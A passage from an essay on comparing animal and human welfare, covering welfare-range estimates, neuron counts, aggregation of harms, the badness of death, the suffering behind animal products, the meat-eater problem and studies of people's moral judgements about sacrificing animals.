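| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 |

Salmon had a median of 0.056 in 2023, ranging from 0 to 0.513. Fish scored low partly because the team thought carp and salmon had only about a 33% chance of being sentient, compared with 90% for chickens. Duffy's report shows that the starting point for both fish was an earlier estimate for crabs.

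The book's figure for shrimps, 0.27, is odd. According to the forum discussion *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, the book gives shrimps a 40% chance of being sentient. If 0.27 already accounts for that chance, a sentient shrimp would have a welfare range of about 0.68, well above a pig's. Counting traits and neurons seems unlikely to produce that result. Grilo's list may instead give the figure before the adjustment, in which case the adjusted mean is about 0.11.

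Fischer told Grilo that the team now endorses only what is in the book, and that people should pay attention to orders of magnitude rather than exact numbers. In 2023 the team also made broader judgements that were less precise than the figures in its table. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, it was 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another, and 60% confident that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges.

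To apply a welfare range to the four pain levels, we must also assume that disabling pain takes up the same share of a shrimp's range as of a human's. An hour of disabling pain in a shrimp would then be as bad as about two minutes in a human if we use the 2023 median welfare range, or 16 minutes if we use a range of 0.27.

### From a welfare range to a moral weight

A welfare range describes what an animal can feel. A moral weight is the adjustment that makes a benefit to an animal comparable with a benefit to a person. Fischer explains in *New Open Access Book* that the two are the same only on certain controversial assumptions.

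One of these assumptions is hedonism, which lets us treat intensity of feeling as the whole of welfare. Another is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A chicken's range of 0.332 compares experiences at a moment and leaves out lifespan, so even with both assumptions it doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens. Rethink Priorities gives the example of an animal with half the human range that lives for 10 years instead of 80. Its lifetime capacity for welfare is a sixteenth of a person's.

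Most decisions concern smaller changes, so we need to know how much of its welfare range an animal gains or loses. In another of Rethink Priorities' examples, human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. A hen is at −2.5 in a cage and −1.25 in a cage-free barn, so moving her to the barn gains 1.25 units. A person in full health is 50 units above neutral, so a year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.025 healthy human years. Ambitious Impact makes a similar conversion when it calculates suffering-adjusted days.

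This example assumes that an animal's worst experiences are as bad as its best ones are good. If a chicken's welfare instead ran from −9 to 1, her range would still be a tenth of a human's. But the same proportional improvement would add 2.25 units, and the barn would be worth 0.045 healthy human years.

People who reject hedonism may think that autonomy, knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, which could make the human welfare range much wider. Rethink Priorities argues that this would reduce the animals' figures by only about two thirds, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on almost any theory of welfare. A two-thirds cut would bring the book's figure for chickens to about 0.13. The reduction matters most when helping animals is weighed against saving or extending a human life. Friendship and knowledge are mostly irrelevant when we compare a chicken's pain with a person's,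 so even someone who values them can use the estimates of intensity.

Someone who rejects unitarianism could accept that a chicken's welfare range is 0.40 and still hold that her welfare counts for only a tenth as much as the same amount of human welfare, which would give her a moral weight of 0.04. Rethink Priorities finds this kind of view very hard to defend, but no discovery about chickens could settle whether it is right.

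### Does the method favour animals?

Assuming hedonism is one of four ways the method may favour animals, since hedonism leaves out goods that humans may have more of. Another is scoring traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that shrimps and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Rethink Priorities accepts the criticism but doesn't know how to grade a trait like parental care without building in a bias towards humans.

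The literature review also found few cases in which an animal lacked a trait. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and thinks it might justify cutting the estimates by 25% to 50%, though not by 90%. Traits that nobody has studied count as absent, which biases the estimates downward. Replying to Brobin, Fischer says that correcting for missing research would raise the figures for fish and flies and that grading the traits would lower some figures, but that nobody knows which effect is larger.

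Averaging across models also sets a minimum for the results. In the book, the model on which all species are equal has 10% of the weight, so a sentient animal's average range is at least 0.1 whatever its traits. Grilo found a similar problem in the 2023 version. A Rethink Priorities spreadsheet applied one of that version's models to organisms left out of the published results. The model gave bacteria a range of 0.074 if they are sentient, and it gave nematode worms 0.389, more than the 0.296 it gave shrimps.

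Fischer replied that the team had built the models for practical questions about farmed animals, not for organisms that are extremely unlikely to be sentient. That is a fair defence of the figures for pigs and chickens, but it is less reassuring for shrimps and insects, whose estimates are low enough for the floor to make a large difference.

He also calls the models toys that nobody should trust on their own. He says they make sense only alongside a broader argument that species probably differ little if hedonism is true, and a rule that anyone who claims a difference has to justify it. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* makes the broader argument. A more sophisticated mind might distinguish 99 grades of pain where a simpler one distinguishes three, yet the worst pain could be equally intense for both. Humans can also reason about how to avoid danger, so chickens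 may need stronger pain to learn the same lesson.

The same piece warns against relying on the intuition that chickens feel less than we do, because we can't check such intuitions and they are easily swayed. Bratanova and colleagues (2011) told people about an unfamiliar marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that humans hunt it for food thought it less capable of suffering than those who didn't.

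These arguments show that similar ranges are possible and wouldn't be very surprising, which is all that Rethink Priorities claims for them. Because they don't show that the ranges are similar, the starting figures depend heavily on the rule about who has to justify a difference. Someone who thinks an enormous difference in brain size is already a justification will start from much lower figures.

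### Neuron counts

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a chicken brain about 220 million and a shrimp brain perhaps 80,000. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's range would be about 1/390 of a human's and a shrimp's about a millionth.

There are good reasons to doubt that the strength of an animal's feelings is proportional to its number of neurons. Brobin, drawing on work by Adam Shriver, notes that many neurons may serve only cognitive tasks, such as doing mathematics. Neurons also differ in size, in how fast they fire and in how many connections they have. The counts can also be inaccurate. For example, the project's figure for carp and salmon is a low estimate taken from zebrafish, which are much smaller.

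Grilo takes a middle position. One can write the welfare range as

(animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^k

One formula makes a species' welfare range proportional to its neuron count raised to an exponent, k. If k is 1, the range is proportional to the neuron count itself, and if k is 0, all species have the same range. Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 accounts for about 79% of the variation in the book's estimates, although the book's method doesn't use this formula. Brobin suggests that the formula fits because the traits on the method's list are mostly cognitive abilities, which may require more neurons. If so, the fit shows that the method gives cleverer animals higher estimates, not that they feel more.

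For his own estimates, Grilo takes the geometric mean of an animal's 2023 welfare range and its neuron count as a fraction of a human's. This gives 0.029 for chickens and 0.00017 for shrimps, which are lower than their 2023 welfare ranges by factors of 11 and about 180. He doesn't claim to know that this is the right compromise, but the larger drop for shrimps shows how much more the dispute matters for very small animals.

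### The two-envelopes problem

Rethink Priorities measures every animal's welfare against a human's, and that choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose we think a hen's pain is equally likely to be as bad as a human's or a hundredth as bad.

| Fixed unit | If equally bad | If a hundredth as bad | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hour of hen pain, in human hours | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| One hour of human pain, in hen hours | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |

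Suppose we can spare either one person or ten hens an hour of this pain. Measured in human hours, helping the hens is worth 5.05 and helping the person is worth 1. Measured in hen hours, helping the hens is worth 10 and helping the person is worth 50.5. Our beliefs are the same in both calculations, but we would help the hens based on the first and the person based on the second.

The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Whichever you are holding, a similar calculation seems to show that you should swap.

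One reply is that we should use human units because we know from experience what human pain is like, but are unsure about the hen's. This seems right if we are uncertain only about how much hens feel. It is less convincing if we are also unsure which moral theory is true, for example whether equal welfare counts equally, because the theories may not share a unit in which we can hold the value of human pain fixed.

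We could instead take the geometric mean of the two possibilities. It gives 0.1 human hours per hen hour and 10 hen hours per human hour, which are consistent. But a geometric mean isn't an expected value, so someone who wants to do the most good on average has no obvious reason to use it. It also falls to zero if there is any chance that the animal feels nothing.

Rethink Priorities chose medians for its main table in 2023. Medians also mostly avoid the dependence on units, but they have a similar drawback for someone who cares about averages. That year, the mean for shrimps was about six times the median.

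### The zoo manager's budget

Browning opens her paper with a zoo manager who has some money left for renovations. The manager could buy a heated rock for a lion or new logs as shelter for a tank of ten lungfish. Which would improve welfare more?

The similarity assumptions that worked for the otters are hard to defend for lions and lungfish, which may differ greatly in how much they can feel and have few reactions in common. Browning thinks imagining oneself as each animal in turn is no better, because the answer would mostly reflect the manager's own preferences. Estimates based on traits or neurons are also hard to defend, because they assume that a trait goes with the same capacity for feeling in every species.

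Browning doesn't think any one method solves the problem. She recommends choosing a method that suits the task and being open about its assumptions. The manager could decide that each animal's best possible life matters equally, even if the lion's highs are higher. She could also look for a rule that doesn't require comparing animals, such as making some better off and none worse off, but both purchases pass that rule, so it doesn't help her choose between them.

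How much confidence she needs depends on what is at stake. Either purchase would make some animals better off, so a mistake would waste an opportunity but wouldn't harm anyone. She can also look for a break-even point. Suppose the rock would improve the lion's welfare by 20% of its range and the logs would improve each lungfish's by 5%. The logs are then better if a lungfish's range is more than 40% of a lion's. She may not know whether it is, but that is easier to judge than the exact range.

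### Which decisions need a figure for each species?

A farmer choosing between two housing systems for hens doesn't need to know how a hen's welfare range compares with that of other species, because the range would multiply the pain in both systems by the same number and leave their order unchanged. If only the hens' welfare matters, the farmer just needs an ordinal ranking, which is all that standard welfare tools provide, according to Fischer's *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025). But a government deciding whether the improvement justifies more expensive eggs has to weigh a benefit to hens against a cost to people. Unless the answer is obvious, that takes a moral weight as well as a welfare range.

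Comparing harms to two farmed species is harder. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* asks whether docking a pig's tail is worse than trimming a chicken's beak. A charity that could campaign against either practice might need an answer, but a farmer who keeps only pigs does not. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, has begun using parts of the project in its evaluations, according to Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles*.

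A funder choosing between helping hens and helping shrimps can start by asking how many hours of shrimp pain would be as bad as one hour of hen pain at the same level. Published estimates vary widely.

| Basis | Shrimp hours equal to one chicken hour |
|---|---:|
| Book means, as Grilo lists them | 1.5 |
| Book means, if the shrimp figure still needs adjusting for sentience | 3.7 |
| Rethink Priorities' 2023 medians | 11 |
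| Grilo's compromise with neuron counts | 170 |
| Neurons alone | 2,750 |

A shrimp project would rank first on every row if it prevented 10,000 hours of pain for every hour that a hen project prevented at the same cost, and the hen project would rank first on every row if the ratio were one to one. The funder would not have to choose a figure in either case, though she would have to accept that many shrimps' pains can add up to more than one hen's. At 100 shrimp hours for each hen hour, the shrimp project ranks first under the book's figures and the 2023 medians, and the hen project ranks first under both methods that give neurons more weight.

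## Adding harms across many animals, and lives against suffering

If one hen is lame for ten days, or ten hens are lame for one day each, the total number of lame days is the same, but in the second case no hen is lame for more than a day. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), C. S. Lewis described two people side by side, each with a toothache. We can say the room contains twice as much pain, but nobody in it is suffering twice as much. Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word "speciesism", concluded that we should never add pains across individuals and should attend first to whoever suffers most.

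Nobody feels the total suffering in a single life either, since on her tenth day the lame hen doesn't feel the previous nine as well. But the two cases still differ in compensation. A hen whom a vet hurts today to spare her a worse pain next week benefits from it herself, whereas a hen hurt to spare another gets nothing in return. This is a reason to be careful about trading one animal's losses for another's gains, but it doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant. A vet with enough painkiller for either one hen or ten others in the same pain should surely treat the ten.

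### One person and n pigs

Suppose a pig farm is on fire, and a firefighter has time to open only one of two doors. A farm worker is behind one and n pigs are behind the other. Anyone she doesn't reach will die. Suppose also that a pig's death is a hundredth as bad as the worker's.

On full aggregation, she should open the pigs' door if there are more than 100 of them. The same method applies however small each harm is. If the pigs would only get sore eyes for an hour, and that was a ten-millionth as bad as the worker's death, she should leave him to die if there were more than ten million pigs. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that preventing enough mild human headaches can be better than saving a human life.

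Limited aggregation adds up harms only if they are close enough in strength. Eggel and Martin's *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts* applies this idea to conflicts between people and wild animals. They assume that humans matter more than animals, so that wildlife managers can accept their conclusions. They distinguish trivial interests, such as not being startled by hikers, from non-trivial ones, such as staying alive. Many animals' non-trivial interests can outweigh those of a few people, with 1,000 to 1 given as an illustrative ratio, but no number of trivial interests can outweigh a non-trivial one. On their view, farmers may scare wild hogs away from crops the farmers depend on to live, no matter how many hogs enjoy being there. The same principle rules out hunting foxes for fun, even if a great many people would enjoy it.

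The American philosopher Tom Regan took a third view in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He thought many animals have rights and the same inherent value as people, but that death doesn't harm them all equally. In his best-known example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. Regan said the dog should go overboard, because death would take fewer opportunities for satisfaction from the dog than from any of the people. He said the same about a million dogs. This follows from his worse-off principle: if the few would be left worse off than any one of the many would be, we should protect the few, however many others there are. When the harms are comparable, Regan thought we should save the larger number.

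The table applies each view to the fire, with a third version in which only the worker's motorbike is behind the first door.

| Worker's possible loss | Each pig's possible loss | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Worse-off principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His life | Its life | Pigs, if more than 100 | Pigs, if they far outnumber people | Worker, always |
| His life | An hour of sore eyes | Pigs, if more than 10 million | Worker, always | Worker, always |
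| A motorbike | Its life | Pigs, very probably even one | Pigs, even one | Pigs, even one |

All three views imply that we should normally save a pig rather than a motorbike, so someone who only faces choices of that kind doesn't need to decide which view is right.

### Objections to the three views

Most people find it hard to believe that sore eyes could ever outweigh a life. One defence of full aggregation resembles Huemer's argument about speed limits. If a billion people with headaches each drive to a pharmacy, at a one-in-a-billion risk of death, each drive seems reasonable, even though on average one person dies and a billion headaches go away. As with Huemer's argument, one can reply that the drivers took the risk for their own benefit, while the worker in the fire gets nothing from the pigs' relief. Someone who thinks compensation matters can therefore accept the drives and still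 save the worker.

Limited aggregation can rank options inconsistently, so that whichever we choose, another is better. In Eggel and Martin's example, we could save one person from paralysis, 1,000 people from a broken leg or a million people from a migraine. On this view, preventing the broken legs is probably better than preventing the paralysis, and preventing the migraines is probably better than preventing the broken legs. But preventing the paralysis is better than preventing the migraines, because a migraine is too minor to count against paralysis.

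Eggel and Martin reply with an idea from the philosopher David Lefkowitz, who grouped harms into overlapping "orbits". Paralysis and broken legs share an orbit, as do broken legs and migraines, but paralysis and migraines do not. Rankings have to be consistent only within an orbit. This explains why the cycle arises and avoids a sharp break between any two neighbouring harms, but it gives no way to choose when all three options are available.

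Regan's principle avoids such cycles in simple cases like these, since it gives priority to whoever would be worst off. But it also implies that we should save one person from death rather than a billion people from permanent paralysis. Regan defended this by arguing that adding up losses treats individuals as containers for value, and that none of the billion would lose as much as the one who dies. In a 1985 exchange with Regan in the *New York Review of Books*, Peter Singer asked how somebody who would throw a million dogs overboard could refuse to let researchers experiment on one dog to save people. Regan replied that everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, while researchers put the dog in danger for the benefit of others.

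### Animals with very little welfare to lose

On most estimates, a pig loses a lot by dying, but a bee's life might contain less than a thousandth of the welfare in a human life. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) asks whether saving animals like bees, in any number, could ever take priority over saving a person. He measures welfare over a whole lifetime, so a shorter lifespan gives an animal a narrower welfare range.

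One simple argument says that benefits to bees could never add up to outweigh saving a person, because the most we can do for a bee is tiny by comparison and no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a large one, just as no number of cured headaches seems to outweigh a life. Lohmar tests this on an imaginary species that we could benefit a million times more than any human being. The argument then implies that we should help one of these creatures instead of a billion people, even though the people would gain about a thousand times as much in total, and hardly anyone would accept that. We could reply that human benefits are large enough to be added up against any larger benefit and that a bee's are not, but Lohmar finds this threshold suspiciously convenient, since the imaginary creatures would presumably set it just above us.

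He also gives two arguments for low-welfare animals, one from fairness and one from empathy. On fairness, he argues that we can nearly always save human lives by giving money to a good charity, so absolute priority for people would mean never spending anything on these animals, however much good it did. It might even rule out taking a minute to let a trapped bee out of a room, because enough saved minutes could help a person. On empathy, he argues that a bee's life is short and perhaps dim, but it is all the bee has. Lohmar thinks it would be arrogant to treat that as irrelevant whenever something important to us is at stake.

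His tentative principle compares benefits in two ways. Let b be the size of a benefit and R the recipient's welfare range, and let k be the smallest ratio that counts as sufficiently large. The first benefit is relevant to the second, meaning that enough of it could outweigh the second, if

b₁ / b₂ ≥ k  or  (b₁ / R₁) / (b₂ / R₂) ≥ k

A bee's life passes the second test against a human life because it is most of what a bee can have. A human headache fails both tests against a human life. Lohmar keeps the first test because the second alone would require us to save one bee rather than cure any number of human headaches, even if each headache were as bad as the bee's death.

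This gives the right answer in each of his cases, but together the answers form a cycle like the one with paralysis and migraines. Suppose that a headache and a bee's death are equally bad, and that each is a hundred-millionth as bad as a person's death. If relevant harms add up, saving 200 million bees is better than saving the person, and curing 400 million headaches is better than saving the bees. Yet saving the person is better than curing any number of headaches. Lohmar doesn't regard his arguments as decisive, and accepting them wouldn't by itself mean helping bees first, because there would still have to be enough bees.

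### Why death harms an animal

To compare deaths with suffering, we need some idea of what an animal loses by dying. The usual answer is the deprivation account, on which death harms an animal by taking away the good experiences she would otherwise have had. The size of the harm is the value of those experiences minus any suffering she avoids.

Eggel and Martin adopt Jeff McMahan's version from *The Ethics of Killing*, in which the badness of death also depends on how strongly memories, plans and expectations connect an individual to her future. The weaker the connection, the less she loses now by missing that future. This is meant to explain why death is worse for a ten-year-old than for a foetus, although the foetus loses more years. It also implies that death is less bad for most animals than for most people.

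Suppose a lame cow needs three weeks of painful treatment and could then have five good years. Let each week of treatment count as −10 and each good year as +20. On the simple account, killing her now would deprive her of 100 units of good and spare her 30 of pain, so she would lose 70 overall. If she is only weakly connected to the good years, we might count them at half their value, which reduces her loss to 20. Treatment is better for her as long as the good years count for more than 30% of their value.

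Eggel and Martin (2022), in *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks*, argue against the view that an animal with no plans for the future loses nothing by dying painlessly. They reply that newborn babies have no plans either, and that we don't think it is fine to kill them painlessly.

The deprivation account has the uncomfortable implication that many farm animals lose little or nothing in a cull, because farms give them such bad or short lives. Eggel and Martin leave factory farms out of their argument about culling because the animals on them would probably be better off dead. Even on a good farm, a cull takes away only the time before slaughter, which may be a few weeks for a chicken. In 2020, authorities had millions of farmed mink killed to stop them spreading the coronavirus, but the fur industry was going to kill those mink anyway.

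### Beef, chicken and eggs

People who want to eat fewer animal products often ask which to give up first. Faunalytics, a research organisation for animal advocates, estimates the number of animals killed and the "days of suffering" behind each product. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) presents the latest estimates, which cover 97 products in the United States and now include figures for Britain. Chicken, fish and eggs generally rank as the most harmful per serving, and dairy products as the least. Eggs rank high on days of suffering but lower on deaths, because one hen lays many eggs.

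A rough calculation shows why. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024) gives about 1.7 kg of meat per chicken and 360 kg per cow. Assume a chicken lives 42 days, a beef cow lives 18 months, and a hen lives 80 weeks and lays 20 kg of eggs. Hatcheries kill about one male chick for every laying hen, usually at a day old.

| Product | Animals killed per kg | Days of animal life per kg |
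|---|---:|---:|
| Beef | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| Chicken | 0.6 | 25 |
| Eggs | 0.1 | 28 |

These figures show a pattern similar to Faunalytics' estimates, although they leave out wasted food, deaths before slaughter, fish caught for feed and changes in market prices, which Faunalytics includes. Producing chicken kills about six times as many animals as producing eggs, but the days are too close to rank on such crude assumptions. Someone who replaces chicken with eggs would prevent deaths but perhaps no suffering. Replacing either with beef would reduce both deaths and suffering, although Our World in Data notes that beef emits about five times as much greenhouse gas per kilogram as chicken.

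The rankings by deaths and by days of suffering also differ for wild fish. In the discussion of Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026), Bryant explains that a wild-caught fish counts as one death and one day of suffering, the day people catch it. A meal of ten small wild fish would then involve ten deaths and ten days of suffering. A 200 g chicken meal involves about an eighth of a death and five days, so the fish meal is about 85 times worse by deaths but only twice as bad by days.

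Faunalytics' *Animal Product Impact Scales* count every day of an animal's life as a "day of suffering", whatever its quality, so the name is misleading. Faunalytics worries that judgements about quality would be biased. That is a fair concern, but giving a cow at pasture the same score as a caged hen is also a judgement, and it probably understates the difference between beef and chicken. Our World in Data cites a British study in which chicken farms failed most minimum standards for a good life, while beef farms passed nearly all of them.

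We can use break-even weights again to allow for the difference between species. On the table's figures, beef would be worse than chicken only if a day of a cow's life was more than 16 times as bad as a day of a chicken's. If we count only deaths, a cow's death would have to be more than 200 times as bad as a chicken's. Reducing Suffering's *How much direct suffering is caused by various animal foods* also ranks eggs and poultry as causing more direct suffering per kilogram than pork, beef and milk. The order is therefore fairly secure for the animals people eat, though it leaves out most effects on wild animals.

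The exact numbers are less certain. Bryant reports that chicken luncheon meat causes more than nine days of suffering per serving, the most of any product. At 25 days per kilogram, nine days would require 360 g of chicken, so either the adjustments or the assumed serving must be large. Earlier versions also multiplied the deaths of feed fish by the lifespan of the animal that ate them, which treated an anchovy fed to a pig as if it had suffered for as long as the pig lived. The new version corrects this. The American and British estimates broadly agree, which reassures Bryant, but they use much the same method, so their agreement is a better check on the national data than on the formula.

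Feed can greatly affect the number of deaths attributed to pork. Better Food Foundation (2026), a charity that encourages canteens to serve more plant-based food, counts 0.058 animals per 200 g pork meal, or one animal per 3.4 kg of meat. A pig yields far more meat than that, so most of the animals counted must be others, chiefly feed fish. Faunalytics has since cut its own estimate of deaths for pork because newer data show that pigs eat a much smaller share of the fishmeal.

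### Deaths in crop fields

Growing crops kills animals too. Harvesters crush mice, farmers poison them, and predators catch them after harvest, when the crop no longer hides them. In 2003, the animal scientist Steven Davis estimated that growing crops kills about 15 animals per hectare each year and that pasture farming kills about half as many. He argued that a diet including grass-fed beef might therefore kill fewer animals than a vegan one.

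Gaverick Matheny replied in the same year that Davis should have compared deaths per unit of food. By Matheny's figures, one hectare of soy and maize produces as much protein as ten hectares of pasture for beef. At Davis's own death rates, producing that much protein kills 15 animals on cropland and 75 on pasture, not counting the cattle themselves.

In *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018), Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey reviewed existing estimates and extrapolated a total of 7.3 billion animal deaths a year in the United States, but argued that this was probably much too high, partly because the evidence comes from a few places and species. The palaeontologist Mike Archer had estimated that 100 mice per hectare are killed each year in Australia, but farmers there poison huge numbers of mice during plagues, and other countries don't have plagues on that scale. In a British study that tracked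 33 wood mice through a harvest, the machinery killed only about 3%, but predators killed roughly half of them afterwards.

Fischer and Lamey also ask which deaths to count, a question that better counts wouldn't settle. An owl that catches a mouse in a bare field might otherwise have caught a different mouse somewhere else. Some field mice exist only because the crop feeds them. Whether the farmer is responsible for such deaths is partly a moral question, and different answers change the totals a great deal.

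The objection is far more serious for beef than for chicken. At 15 deaths per hectare and Matheny's yields, a plant meal with 50 g of protein kills about 0.00075 animals. Better Food Foundation's figure for the cattle killed per beef meal is 0.00066, which is low enough for field deaths to decide the comparison. If we add the deaths on pasture, grass-fed beef kills about 0.0044 animals per meal, and crops would have to kill about 88 animals per hectare to match it. Archer's figure is above that and Davis's is far below. A chicken meal kills 0.118 animals. Crops would have to kill more than 2,300 animals per hectare to match that, and growing chicken feed causes field deaths too. So field deaths might be a reason to prefer some kinds of beef to some kinds of grain, but they are no reason to eat chicken.

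### The meat-eater problem

If eating animals causes so much suffering, it might seem bad to save the lives of people who eat them. Michael Plant raises this in *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022). The puzzle is awkward for anyone who agrees with Singer both that we must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond and that meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. The argument goes roughly like this:

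1. A stranger whose life we save will probably go on eating animal products for years.
2. This will cause farmers to raise more animals than they otherwise would.
3. Most of those animals will have lives with more suffering than happiness.
4. Their suffering, added together, will be greater than the good that the rescue does for the stranger and everyone else.
5. So saving the stranger will cause more harm than it prevents.

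We can conclude that we shouldn't save the stranger only if we also assume that it is wrong to do something we expect to cause more harm than good.

The fourth premise depends on what the person eats. Our World in Data calculates that the average person in the European Union would eat about 40 chickens a year if all their meat came from chickens. Over 40 years, that is 1,600 chickens and about 184 years of chicken life. The chickens' suffering would outweigh 40 years of human life if the average chicken day was more than about a fifth as bad as the average human day was good. Someone who ate two chickens a year would account for only nine years of chicken life, so a chicken day would have to be more than four times as bad as a human day was good. Charities that save lives mostly work in poor countries, where people eat much less meat, though they may eat more as they get richer. Counting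 fish and eggs would strengthen the argument.

Another reply is that people affect wild animals as well as farmed ones, perhaps far more. They clear land and catch fish, and nobody knows whether this increases or reduces suffering in the wild. In the discussion of the Faunalytics scales, Bryant says the net effect on wild animals would be extremely difficult to predict. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt the conclusion, but it is also a reason to doubt that saving people does more good than harm overall, and it makes the case for giving up meat less certain.

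Some people reject the adding up of harms in the fourth premise. Under Regan's worse-off principle, the number of chickens makes no difference if death is worse for the stranger than a miserable life is for any one chicken. Limited aggregation gives a weaker reason to reject the premise, because months of severe pain are not a trivial harm. A heavy meat-eater's 1,600 chickens would exceed Eggel and Martin's illustrative ratio of 1,000 to 1, though the other person's 80 would not.

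The stranger may be responsible for what he eats in a way that the rescuer is not. But a shopper who buys factory-farmed chicken doesn't hurt the birds herself either, and DeGrazia still argues that she shouldn't pay the people who do. Someone who defends both rescue and vegetarianism would need to explain why the shopper is responsible and the rescuer isn't. One difference is that the shopper pays for the harm directly, while the rescuer only makes it possible for somebody else to choose it.

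The reply probably closest to what most people believe is that a drowning child has a claim to our help regardless of the total effects of her future life. Doctors likewise treat patients whether or not they eat meat. Accepting this reply means rejecting the premise that we shouldn't do anything likely to cause more harm than good. The rescuer can still help the chickens by giving money to a campaign for better farms. Doing both may well be better overall than doing neither, but that wouldn't show that the rescue alone reduced suffering.

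## Harming some animals to help others

A vet who gives her last painkiller to ten hens instead of one hasn't harmed the hen she leaves out, but killing that hen to save the other ten would harm it. Most people believe that humans are protected by constraints, which are rules against harming one individual to help others even when this would do more good in total. That is why the surgeon in Thomson's example may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients. If constraints protect only humans, a wildlife manager or laboratory scientist considering harming an animal need only ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

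### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick considered a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, it is wrong to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, but acceptable to sacrifice an animal if the benefits to people or other animals are greater than the loss. Immanuel Kant thought that rational beings have a worth that no benefit to others can outweigh. He gave animals much less moral weight than the view Nozick described, and objected to cruelty towards them only because it could make us crueller to people.

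*Three and a half ways to a hybrid view in animal ethics* (Killoren and Streiffer, 2022) calls theories of this type hybrid views. Few philosophers defend one, and Nozick didn't accept his own slogan. But a hybrid view seems to fit many ordinary practices. For instance, people who approve of a well-run zoo would be horrified by a similar institution for humans, however happy the inmates were.

The simplest argument for a hybrid view appeals to our reactions to cases. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) quotes Thomson's remark that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five, and Shelly Kagan, who rejects the hybrid view but expected most people to accept killing one rabbit to save five others. In both examples, the victims and the beneficiaries belong to the same species. Even if a rabbit's life were worth a thousandth of a person's, five rabbits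 would still be worth five times as much as one, so the low value of rabbits can't explain why people would accept killing one rabbit to save five but not killing one person to save five.

### Killing ten to save a hundred

Kagan was guessing about what most people think. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues tested his guess in ten studies and a pretest, with 4,662 people recruited online, mostly Americans. In the first study, 905 people each read about a virus that would kill either 100 humans or 100 animals of one of five species. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy members of the same species, who would die. Participants rated killing the ten from 1 ("absolutely morally wrong") to 7 ("absolutely morally right"). They then gave the smallest number saved that would justify it, or answered that nothing would.

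| Species | Average rating | Never right | Median number saved to justify killing ten | Difference from humans (d) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 | |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 | 0.81 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 | 0.81 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 | 0.94 |
| Chimpanzees | about 4.6 | 30% | 45 | 0.96 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 | 1.13 |

The last column divides the difference in ratings by the spread of people's answers, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. (The paper prints 4.35 for chimpanzees, the same as for dogs, but its effect sizes imply about 4.6.)

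Kagan was right that people are much more willing to sacrifice animals. But a strict utilitarian would kill ten pigs to save 11, while the typical participant required saving 50. Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people believe in constraints for animals too, and that these constraints get weaker the less people value the species, a pattern they call multilevel weighted deontology. I would not rely on the exact numbers, since participants had just read about saving 100 and may have started from that figure.

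The same pattern appeared when 400 participants judged a version of the trolley problem. Pushing one zebra off a footbridge to save five got an average rating of 3.95, against 2.86 for pushing a human. Diverting the trolley with a switch got 5.03 for zebras and 4.19 for humans. So people cared about how the zebra died as well as how many survived, which a purely utilitarian attitude to animals wouldn't explain.

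A higher rating for killing pigs could mean that people mind harming pigs less, or that they care more about saving the larger number. To separate the two, the researchers gave 113 people ten dilemmas about either pigs or humans. In half of them, the harm would save a larger number. In the other half it would do more harm than good, but whoever caused it would gain something, such as money. Let h be the probability that someone condemns harm that saves more, and s the probability that she condemns harm that saves fewer. Then

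concern for totals: U = s − h

aversion to harming: D = h / (1 − U)

The researchers converted ratings into probabilities, so that a rating of 1 counts as a 100% chance of condemning the act and a 7 as no chance. If we apply the formulas to the group averages, aversion to harming (D) is about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, while concern for totals (U) is about 0.25 for humans and 0.34 for pigs. The researchers instead calculated the scores person by person. They found a large difference in aversion to harming (d = 1.15) and a smaller, statistically non-significant difference in concern for totals (d = 0.44). With only 113 people, the study could have missed a real difference in concern for totals, so both factors may contribute to the different judgments about humans and pigs.

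### Why people protect humans more

Caviola and colleagues then tested several explanations for why people protect humans more, including that humans are more intelligent. Intelligence does seem to matter a little. In a study with 625 participants, people gave somewhat more protection to imaginary aliens who could make plans than to those who acted on instinct. But when 233 people compared sacrificing chimpanzees with sacrificing humans whose cognitive impairments left them less intelligent than the chimpanzees, they still protected the humans more (3.47 against 4.43, d = 0.50).

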